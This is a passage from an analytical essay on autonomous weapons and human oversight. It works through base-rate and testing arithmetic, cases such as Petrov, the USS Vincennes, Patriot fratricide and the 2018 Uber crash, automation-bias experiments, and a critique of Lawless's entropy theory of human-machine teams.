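However, an attacker who takes every feasible precaution and makes an honest mistake has not broken these rules. Likewise, an occasional error would not by itself make an autonomous weapon unlawful, so it matters a great deal how often the weapon errs and whether anyone can know this beforehand.

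### Why an accurate machine can be wrong most of the time

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants. A machine detects 95 percent of combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians as combatants. It would flag 19 of the 20 combatants and 49 of the 980 civilians. If it fired at everyone it flagged, 49 of the 68 people it attacked, or 72 percent, would be civilians.

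The result depends heavily on how many combatants there are to begin with. The next table uses the same invented machine in three places.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

An accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging whether a weapon can respect distinction unless one also knows where the army will use it. The designers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent for 95 percent of the flagged people in the first row to be combatants.

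A soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly. Soldiers can improve their accuracy by looking again and considering what else is happening, and a machine can do some of this too. If a second, independent check were as accurate as the first, about 18 combatants and two or three civilians would remain flagged, and the share of combatants would rise to 88 percent. But two checks are seldom fully independent. Software that mistakes a broom for a rifle will probably make the same mistake a second later.

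### How many clean tests would be enough?

Before using such a weapon, an army would want to know its failure rate. Suppose the weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if the weapon completes n trials without failing, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

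The same calculation gave a limit of about 1 in 550 for Auto GCAS after 1,670 recoveries. A simulator could run 3,000 trials of a weapon cheaply, but they would show only how it performs in the simulator. Field trials are more realistic but much more expensive, and nobody can ethically stage them with real wounded people.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the trials are a fair sample of future use. An enemy will try to create situations that the testers left out. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 uses under test conditions. The enemy then finds a trick that fools it half the time, such as copying a tank's heat signature near houses, and uses the trick in one encounter out of ten. The overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 20. These figures are invented too, but they show how a weapon could legitimately pass every test and still be dangerous a month later.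 The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems.

The manufacturer can update the software to defeat the trick, but the failure rate measured in the old trials may not apply to the new version. The ICRC also says that states must repeat their legal review if a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Enemies deceive soldiers too, but a trick that works against one copy of a program will probably work against every copy, whereas soldiers differ from one another.

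### Certifying the weapon instead of approving each shot

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for demanding proof that autonomous weapons perform well rather than demanding meaningful human control, though she acknowledges that engineers don't yet know how to test them properly. She thinks a person deciding under time pressure, with too much information and some of it wrong, often has little real control. In 1994, for example, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

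Cummings proposes two levels of certification. People would first certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Manufacturers and armed forces would also have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks launching a weapon that passed could be more ethical than relying on a person. She would also end American weapon makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

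The Tomahawk cruise missile already meets her standard for well-mapped fixed targets such as buildings and bridges. In 2019 she judged that weapons for moving targets could not meet it, because computer vision could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so that judgment may be out of date. But better recognition doesn't remove the testing problem, because a battlefield will still produce situations that nobody tested.

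Another of her examples shows a limit of certifying weapons. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error. The bomb could have passed any accuracy test and still hit the embassy, because the error, as in Minab, was in the information about the target.

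The calculations above also suggest that a useful certificate would have to specify the kind of target and the kind of place, because the same machine can be right 99 percent of the time in one area and 28 percent in another. It would also need an expiry date, because the enemy adapts. With such limits, certification comes fairly close to the restrictions the ICRC wants. But the ICRC would still have the commander judge every possible strike when activating the weapon, whatever tests it has passed. The ICRC is right about this, because a certificate can't show how many civilians are in the area that day.

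### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), an experienced soldier, uses his own worst mistake to argue against handing lethal decisions to machines. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet hit one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

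Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions. But he would leave the decision to a person in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean.

His story supports Arkin at least as well as it supports him. The men had been fighting for 20 hours and expected the enemy to approach, and they interpreted what they saw accordingly. Human judgment did not prevent the mistake, because every report Ramos received supported the same conclusion. Their agreement may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, since the snipers and the machine-gunners could have been watching the same movement. A machine given only those reports would probably have fired too. To do better, it would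 have needed more information, such as the position of every Ranger. Ramos accepted responsibility, which no machine could do, but only after the shots had been fired.

The dispute between Arkin and his critics depends partly on how often soldiers make such mistakes, which a single incident cannot show. Arkin compares a survey of soldiers with what he hopes machines will do, and Cummings compares a few notorious accidents with the known weaknesses of computer vision. A fair test would give people and machines the same situations, information and time, and count the unlawful attacks each made and the lawful ones each missed. The Pentagon's 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts comes closer, but it covered only object recognition. A fair test should also include soldiers who receive the machine's advice and make the final decision themselves, as Ramos recommends. These soldiers might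 catch the machine's errors or trust it too much to look for them.

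## Does a human check make the machine's decision safer?

A person who reviews a machine's answers can catch its errors, but can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 4% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 25 of them but wrongly overrules 38 of the 950 correct answers. Together they are wrong in 63 cases, or 6.3%, which is worse than the machine alone.

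In general, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person catches, and w the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrules. The pair's error rate is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The check reduces errors only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, that is, if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. This becomes harder as the machine improves. The table shows the limit for a person who catches half of the errors.

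| Machine's error rate | Share of correct answers the person can overrule before the check does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is seldom true of weapons. Suppose the 1,000 cases are proposed strikes and the person can only approve or refuse them. The check then prevents 25 strikes on wrong targets but also stops 38 lawful ones. The check is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about one and a half times as bad as a missed lawful one. An officer planning raids on buildings should accept that trade-off, since most of the 38 strikes can go ahead after another look, but a ship's captain can't if the 38 targets are incoming missiles.

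### Petrov and the five missiles

Nobody has published c and w for a real command post, but famous incidents give an idea of what they depend on. In one, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov caught the machine's error by rejecting a false missile warning. As Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), he was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow on 26 September 1983, a tense time between the Soviet Union and the West. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. In an interview quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), Petrov said that he and his crew spent 15 seconds in shock. By then an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff. He could be certain the warning was false only about 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed.

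Petrov expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles, and he doubted the satellites. Ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. He also knew the warning system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning it, and it had entered service before it was fully ready.

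It is uncertain how close the world came to war, because the story depends heavily on Petrov's own account and he could not have launched anything himself. But his reasoning was sound, because real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. An officer who knew less about the software would have found it harder to act on that reasoning during the alarm.

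### The crew of the USS Vincennes

The sensors on the American cruiser USS Vincennes gave correct data, but the crew reached the wrong conclusions. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its operators' consoles displayed, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare the data with what the crew believed.

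On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator once picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airport's distance. From then on, most of the crew treated the airliner as an F-14.

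Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire the two missiles that killed all 290 people on board. The captain learned of the possible threat about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice. In the last 20 to 30 seconds, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him, and later said of the men who had reported to him, "I had no reason to doubt them".

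Navy medical experts suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had become so convinced he was facing an attack that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. Senior commanders disagreed about how much his reports mattered. General Crist of Central Command thought they might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. The American military was judging its own conduct, so its conclusions about blame deserve some caution. The recordings are much stronger evidence that the crew had the correct altitude available and didn't use it.

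Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry contradicts them. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to work out the type from its data. The displays made this harder because the large screens the captain watched could not show altitude in real time.

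### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the mistakes began with the machine. Batteries of Patriot, a ground-based American missile-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted Central Command's conclusion that the Tornado's transponder was faulty and that the battery's crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense". The board's public summary does not give how long either crew had, and its full report is classified.

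The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Trusting it would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the actual share of engagements that were friendly fire at 18%.

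Even a crew that doubted the classification would have had little to check it against. The signal that identifies friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and poor links to other radars could leave a battery "very much alone". The board therefore recommended giving operators more control, and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training.

### Experiments on automation bias

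Accidents are poor evidence of how often people defer to machines, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew gets it right. Researchers have therefore tried to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a room. Half of them saw it perform badly on the way. When the researchers then set off smoke and a fire alarm, all 26 followed the robot. Small follow-up trials brought the total to 42 volunteers, mostly students, according to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*. Some people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. Only mistakes during the emergency discouraged people from following it, and even then a few followed it towards a dark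 room blocked by furniture.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the volunteers may have guessed there was no fire, or followed the robot out of politeness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people behave in mortal danger. It is better evidence that seeing a machine fail once isn't enough to make people check it the next time.

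*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied a decision closer to a military one. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they didn't know its advice was random.

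| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kill decisions reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The online experiment repeated the main result with a more varied group, which makes it more credible. But the task left people very unsure of their answers, and nobody told them whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Deferring to an adviser is reasonable if you have little information and believe the adviser knows more. The researchers say the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit soldiers for it.

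Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked how automation bias varies with knowledge of AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and urban China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

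People with a little knowledge of AI showed the most automation bias, while those who knew more relied on AI less. The survey probably provides little evidence about real experts, because only 25 of its 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and AI knowledge.

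The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The original difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but other differences between the groups could still explain it.

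The cadets were far more resistant than Holbrook's participants, even allowing for the different ways of counting. One likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on an incomplete memory of a brief look.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias.

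Those figures are probably much too high. According to the paper, they cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, about 44% of them with an AI adviser, would produce about 519 rounds with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count people who changed their answers.

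Aversion to a machine's advice may also depend on the question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers on military ethics, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none said they had followed it blindly. These were self-reports, and people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. Still, an officer could plausibly distrust software's judgment of whether a strike is right but trust it too readily about what is in the building.

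In a weapon system, aversion can get people killed, just as automation bias can. A crew that dismisses a correct missile warning may lose the ship, and an officer who ignores a correct warning that civilians are present may kill them. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore isn't enough, since it may raise w as well as c.

### Why approval becomes a formality

A human check is nominal if the person would have approved the machine's proposal whether or not it was right. The most obvious cause is lack of time. In a few seconds, a reviewer can see whether a proposal looks plausible, but can't ask for another image or call someone who knows the area.

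A reviewer with many proposals to check has less time for each one and pays less attention. After seeing 99 good proposals in a row, the reviewer has little reason to expect the next to be bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better machine can therefore weaken the check, because there are fewer errors to catch and people catch a smaller share of them.

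More time doesn't help a reviewer who has no independent information. Someone who sees only the machine's conclusion can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, so will overrule both at the same rate. In the formula, c equals w, and the check does harm whenever the machine is right more than half the time. Several reviews missed the error in Minab partly because the reviewers lacked independent information. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, but the inquiry couldn't establish whether they had reached that view independently.

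Penalties for delay make refusal even harder. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The navy then stressed to its captains that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. After the Vincennes disaster, Crist issued a letter of censure to the adviser who had not checked his console, but the Secretary of Defense ordered him to withdraw it. This had a humane justification, since the adviser had been under extreme pressure. But an officer who studied both cases could reasonably conclude that hesitating was the greater risk to his ship and his career.

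### Can training, time and separate evidence restore the check?

Defenders of human approval can reply that these are faults of badly organised checks and that armies can fix them. There is encouraging but limited evidence that training helps. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often in the two cases (11.7% and 11.4%). This suggests that the cadets considered how reliable the advice was likely to be.

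People who practise with a faulty machine can also learn its errors. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Trainees therefore need exercises in which the machine is sometimes wrong and someone tells them afterwards when it was wrong.

The case for more time is weaker when time is the only change. Time helps when people have something to check and a habit of checking it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which prompting people to think more analytically reduced their overtrust in an AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own participants could study the final image for as long as they liked and committed to an answer before the robot spoke, yet most gave in when it disagreed. The Vincennes adviser,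 by contrast, needed only a moment to look at his console.

Of the things that might make a human check useful, evidence separate from the machine's has the strongest support. Petrov knew the software's weaknesses and could consult a radar network that did not depend on the satellites. The Patriot crews had almost nothing comparable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewer in the opening example gets a reliable second source, and now catches 80% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules only 1% of its correct answers. The pair's error rate falls from 6.3% to just under 2%, compared with 5% for the machine alone. A human check can be very valuable when the person knows something the machine doesn't. Whether explanations from the machine can serve the same purpose is a separate question.

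A human's approval is a real check only if the reviewer has evidence from outside the machine, enough time to use it, practice at spotting the machine's errors, and permission to refuse without being penalized for the delay. An army could test whether its reviewers meet this standard by adding known errors to its list of proposed targets, with a safeguard to ensure that nobody strikes them, and counting how many the reviewers catch. A second team could examine the refusals to see how many good proposals the reviewers rejected. Airports run a similar test when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners inspect.

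The approval rate alone would not show whether a reviewer catches the machine's errors. If a machine is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect reviewer will refuse 5% of its proposals, but so will someone who refuses one in 20 at random. The planted errors would have to include outdated records as well as misread images. A reviewer who can spot a truck that the software has mistaken for a launcher may still approve a clearly pictured building as a target, even though it stopped being part of a military base years ago.

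## Why can the joint action of people and machines become hard to understand?

Someone who reviews proposed targets judges one machine output at a time. But in many human-machine teams, people and machines act at the same time, and what each should do depends on what the other is about to do. For example, the test driver of a self-driving car may have a second or two to judge whether the car will brake. If she wrongly expects it to, neither she nor the car brakes.

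### Shared mental models

In psychology, a mental model is the picture a person uses to explain and predict something. Team members share a mental model when their pictures agree. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report commissioned by the US Air Force, a shared model covers the equipment, the task, how the team works together, and the teammates, including what they know and can do. A shared model lets people anticipate what a colleague will do or need next.

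In studies of human teams, members work together better when their mental models are both similar and accurate. Two pilots who both wrongly believe the autopilot is on are in more danger than two who disagree about it, because the disagreement might make one of them check.

It is less clear how far this applies to machines. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, concludes that researchers don't yet know how such models form between people and AI, or how to measure them. The National Academies describe an experiment in which software took one of the three places in a crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what information the two people would need, so they had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. They also picked up the software's habits, and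 the whole crew's coordination eventually broke down.

A machine's behaviour can also change after its teammates have learned to predict it. Uber once programmed its test cars to wait a second before braking in an emergency, so that the person at the wheel could take over, but later removed the wait. Anyone who had learned the old behaviour would have misjudged when to step in. Uber at least knew what it had changed and could retrain its staff.

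A machine that keeps learning is harder to understand because its behaviour may change without anyone deciding on the change or recording it. Suppose a drone learns over a month of missions to turn back earlier in strong wind. It may now be a better drone, but a soldier who counts on it to watch a valley for another ten minutes will be surprised when it leaves early. Knowing its old behaviour well would make her more confident in her mistaken expectation.

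The machine can also operate on outdated assumptions about the person. Uber designed its test cars on the assumption that an attentive person sat at the wheel, with hands hovering over it. When one operator looked away, her car kept driving as if she were watching.

### The Uber crash, second by second

In March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's recorded data.

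| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path, but not in the car's way | The operator had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then by turns unknown object and vehicle | Nowhere, or along the next lane | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | |
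| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The system registered an emergency and began its one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | An alert sounded, and the system planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turned the wheel |

The sensors tracked the woman until the impact. But whenever her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Instead, it assumed by default that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

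Once the system registered the emergency, only very hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had introduced the one-second wait for such cases because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the wait began. When the wait ended, avoiding the woman still required harder braking than the roughly 0.7 g Uber allowed its system to use. Uber had also ruled out braking hard in that situation merely to soften the impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

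Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency brakes, but Uber switched them off whenever its system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its brakes on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British testing organisation restaged the crash on a track with a dummy and also found that the brakes prevented the collision or greatly reduced the speed at impact.

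The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety procedures and supervision as contributing causes. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB considered her distraction typical of people who monitor a machine that seldom fails.

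### Did the car do its part?

Lawless and colleagues had only the NTSB's preliminary report when they judged that the car had performed well except for failing to share its information.

The final report contradicts the first half of that reading. The system did not perform its part of the task, because it repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian and discarded her track each time. The second half also needs correcting, because the software registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. If it had reported its output aloud three seconds before the impact, the operator might have heard that a vehicle was in the next lane.

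The report does support them about the final moments, since the system gave the alert a full second after it registered the emergency. But an immediate alert would probably have come too late as well. The operator took about a second to turn the wheel after looking up. If she had responded just as quickly to an immediate alert and braked with full force, she would have slowed the car by only about 4 mph.

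A better version of their complaint is that the car could have warned its operator that the system could not identify an object near its lane. The classification began to change repeatedly 3.8 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking could have stopped the car in time until about two seconds before. A warning when the changes began would have left the operator just under two seconds to look up and brake. That might have saved the woman's life, unless classifications changed so often on ordinary drives that operators would have learned to ignore the warning.

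Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, re-examined the crash using the final report and concluded that a lack of interdependence caused it, because the car and its operator acted independently of each other. This is hard to reconcile with how Uber had arranged the test. The car left the hardest braking to the operator, and what she needed to do depended on what the car was about to do. They depended on each other heavily, but neither was set up to notice when the other was failing. Lawless seems to use "interdependence" to mean good teamwork, but in this car the dependence was part of the danger.

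Better software could also have prevented the crash without any teamwork. Uber simulated the situation with newer software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company was testing its own product, but the result is consistent with the faults the NTSB found.

### Lawless's theory of interdependence

Lawless, who teaches at Paine College in Georgia, has a broader theory that he applies to the crash. It starts from research on human teams, especially teams of scientists, in which people who depended closely on one another produced more than they would have separately.

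Lawless explains this by saying that members of a good team have fewer degrees of freedom, meaning quantities that can vary independently. For example, describing where two people are in a field takes four numbers, two for each person. If they are carrying a long table between them, three numbers are enough because the table fixes the distance between them. They have one fewer degree of freedom, but together they can move the table. In Lawless's own example, a small restaurant, the cook, the waiter and the cashier constrain one another in a similar way. Each also sees a different part of the business, so an observer can't combine their reports into a single story.

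Lawless concludes that nobody can divide a good team's performance into individual contributions. He cites a National Academies report that states that team performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". Quandt (2023) also argues in *‘Human-AI Teaming’* that this observation supports a mathematical and physical model of human-machine teams.

The committee wrote the sentence while explaining what a team is, drawing on older literature, and did not present it as an experimental result. It is good evidence of how specialists think about teams, but it gives no reason to expect that the explanation lies in physics.

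### Two choices and one result

Some teams work as Lawless describes. In an invented example, a medic and a robot enter a building with two rooms, and each has time to search only one. They succeed only if they choose different rooms. Each chooses left or right at random, with equal probability and without knowing the other's choice.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The chance of success here is one half, so there is one bit to learn about the result. Someone who finds out that the robot went left still puts the chance of success at one half, because the medic may be in either room. The robot's choice alone therefore carries 0 bits about the result, and so does the medic's. Someone who knows both choices knows the result for certain, so together they carry 1 bit. If R is the robot's choice,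 M the medic's and Y the result, then

I(R; Y) = 0, I(M; Y) = 0, and I(R, M; Y) = 1

An engineer could fully explain why the robot went left, perhaps because that door was closer, without explaining why the search failed. An explanation of the failure has to cover both the robot's choice and the person's.

Few real teams are this extreme. The next table adds two other invented cases.

| Case | Bits from the machine's choice | Bits from the person's choice | Bits from both |
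|---|---|---|---|
| They must choose different rooms, and both choose at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but the person goes left nine times out of ten | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| At least one of them must brake, and each does so half the time | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

In the second case, anyone who knows the medic's habit can tell that the search will probably succeed if the robot goes right. With a good mental model of one member, an observer can use the other's choice to predict the result. The third case is closer to the Uber crash, because either the car or the operator could have prevented it by braking early enough. When members can back each other up, each one's action explains part of the result, which makes the team easier to understand as well as safer.

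### Information theory, physics and analogy

Part of Lawless's theory resembles a standard theorem of information theory. The joint uncertainty about several things is never greater than the sum of the separate uncertainties, and it is smaller whenever the things are related. Lawless writes that a good team as a whole produces less entropy than its members would separately:

S(whole) < S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

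The medic and the robot are an example of this if they agree beforehand to split up. An observer who doesn't know which of them will go left then has one bit of uncertainty about their choices instead of two, and the search always succeeds. The uncertainty is also one bit if the robot always follows the medic into the same room, but then the search always fails. Low entropy therefore doesn't distinguish a good team from a bad one. Lawless accepts that low entropy allows good performance without guaranteeing it, yet he also treats a fall in entropy as the sign that a team fits together well.

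For a team in conflict, Lawless reverses the inequality. The entropy of information theory can't behave that way, so S must stand for something else. He describes S as entropy production, a term from thermodynamics for the disorder a process generates. Engineers can measure this in an engine, but Lawless doesn't explain how to measure it in the structure of a team, and he calls his diagram of a team's energy "notional".

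Another of his equations says that uncertainty about the entropy of a team's structure, multiplied by uncertainty about the entropy of its performance, is roughly constant:

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ≈ C

Lawless's equation looks like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how sharply a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. But Lawless proposes his equation by analogy and gives no value for C, whereas physicists derived Heisenberg's principle from quantum theory and know the value of its constant.

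He also quotes the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who observed that in quantum theory the best possible knowledge of a whole need not include the best possible knowledge of its parts. This does not hold for a car and its operator, because a complete record of what the pair did includes what each of them did. The NTSB set out the actions of each almost to the tenth of a second. It can still be impossible to divide the credit for a joint result, but the example of the two rooms shows this without quantum physics.

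Lawless's evidence comes mostly from companies and countries. He reports that in the Middle East and North Africa, more education among free citizens was associated with more innovation, and he interprets the failed merger of AOL and Time Warner as a case of rising entropy. We can learn little from such findings about people working with machines, and explaining a merger after it has failed does not test his theory. He also holds that people can find the best teams only by trial and error and cannot replicate them, which leaves the theory with few predictions that could turn out wrong.

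It does make one clear prediction, that superfluous members make a team worse. The Uber crash is a reason not to apply this too readily. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that this removed a safeguard, as did switching off Volvo's automatic braking. The National Academies' committee also wants some overlap between roles, so that members of long-lasting teams can cover for one another. Lawless could fairly reply that a backup the team needs one day in a thousand isn't superfluous, but it will look superfluous to a manager who considers only the other days.

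### Should people call a machine a teammate?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a teammate. As the National Academies describe his argument, the term raises expectations that designers can't meet and may leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

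The committee concedes that current AI falls well short of being an effective teammate, but still sees significant value in treating people and AI as a team. In its view, the word "team" doesn't imply that the members are equals or that people give up control. Soldiers have long worked with dogs and sea mammals, whose abilities differ from theirs. A helmet or a map is not a team member, however much a soldier relies on it, because it has no role of its own to coordinate with others. The committee does agree with Shneiderman that giving AI human-like features is misleading.

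Experiments have not settled the question. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compared teams managing a simulated emergency. Teams that mixed people and AI scored higher than all-human teams, but including AI lowered people's sense that the team shared an understanding of its work. That sense did not predict how well a team performed. People's feeling that they understand a machine is therefore poor evidence that they work well with it, and a team may do well while its human members are fairly confused. But nobody in the simulation had to deal with the consequences of that confusion.

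Shneiderman's worry is reasonable for a car like Uber's. A human colleague who saw the operator watching television would have said something, and anyone who expected the same from the car because people called it a teammate would have been badly mistaken. But calling the car a tool would not have solved the problem the committee cares about, because the operator would still have needed to know when the car would leave the braking to her.

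## What does a machine have to explain, to whom and when?

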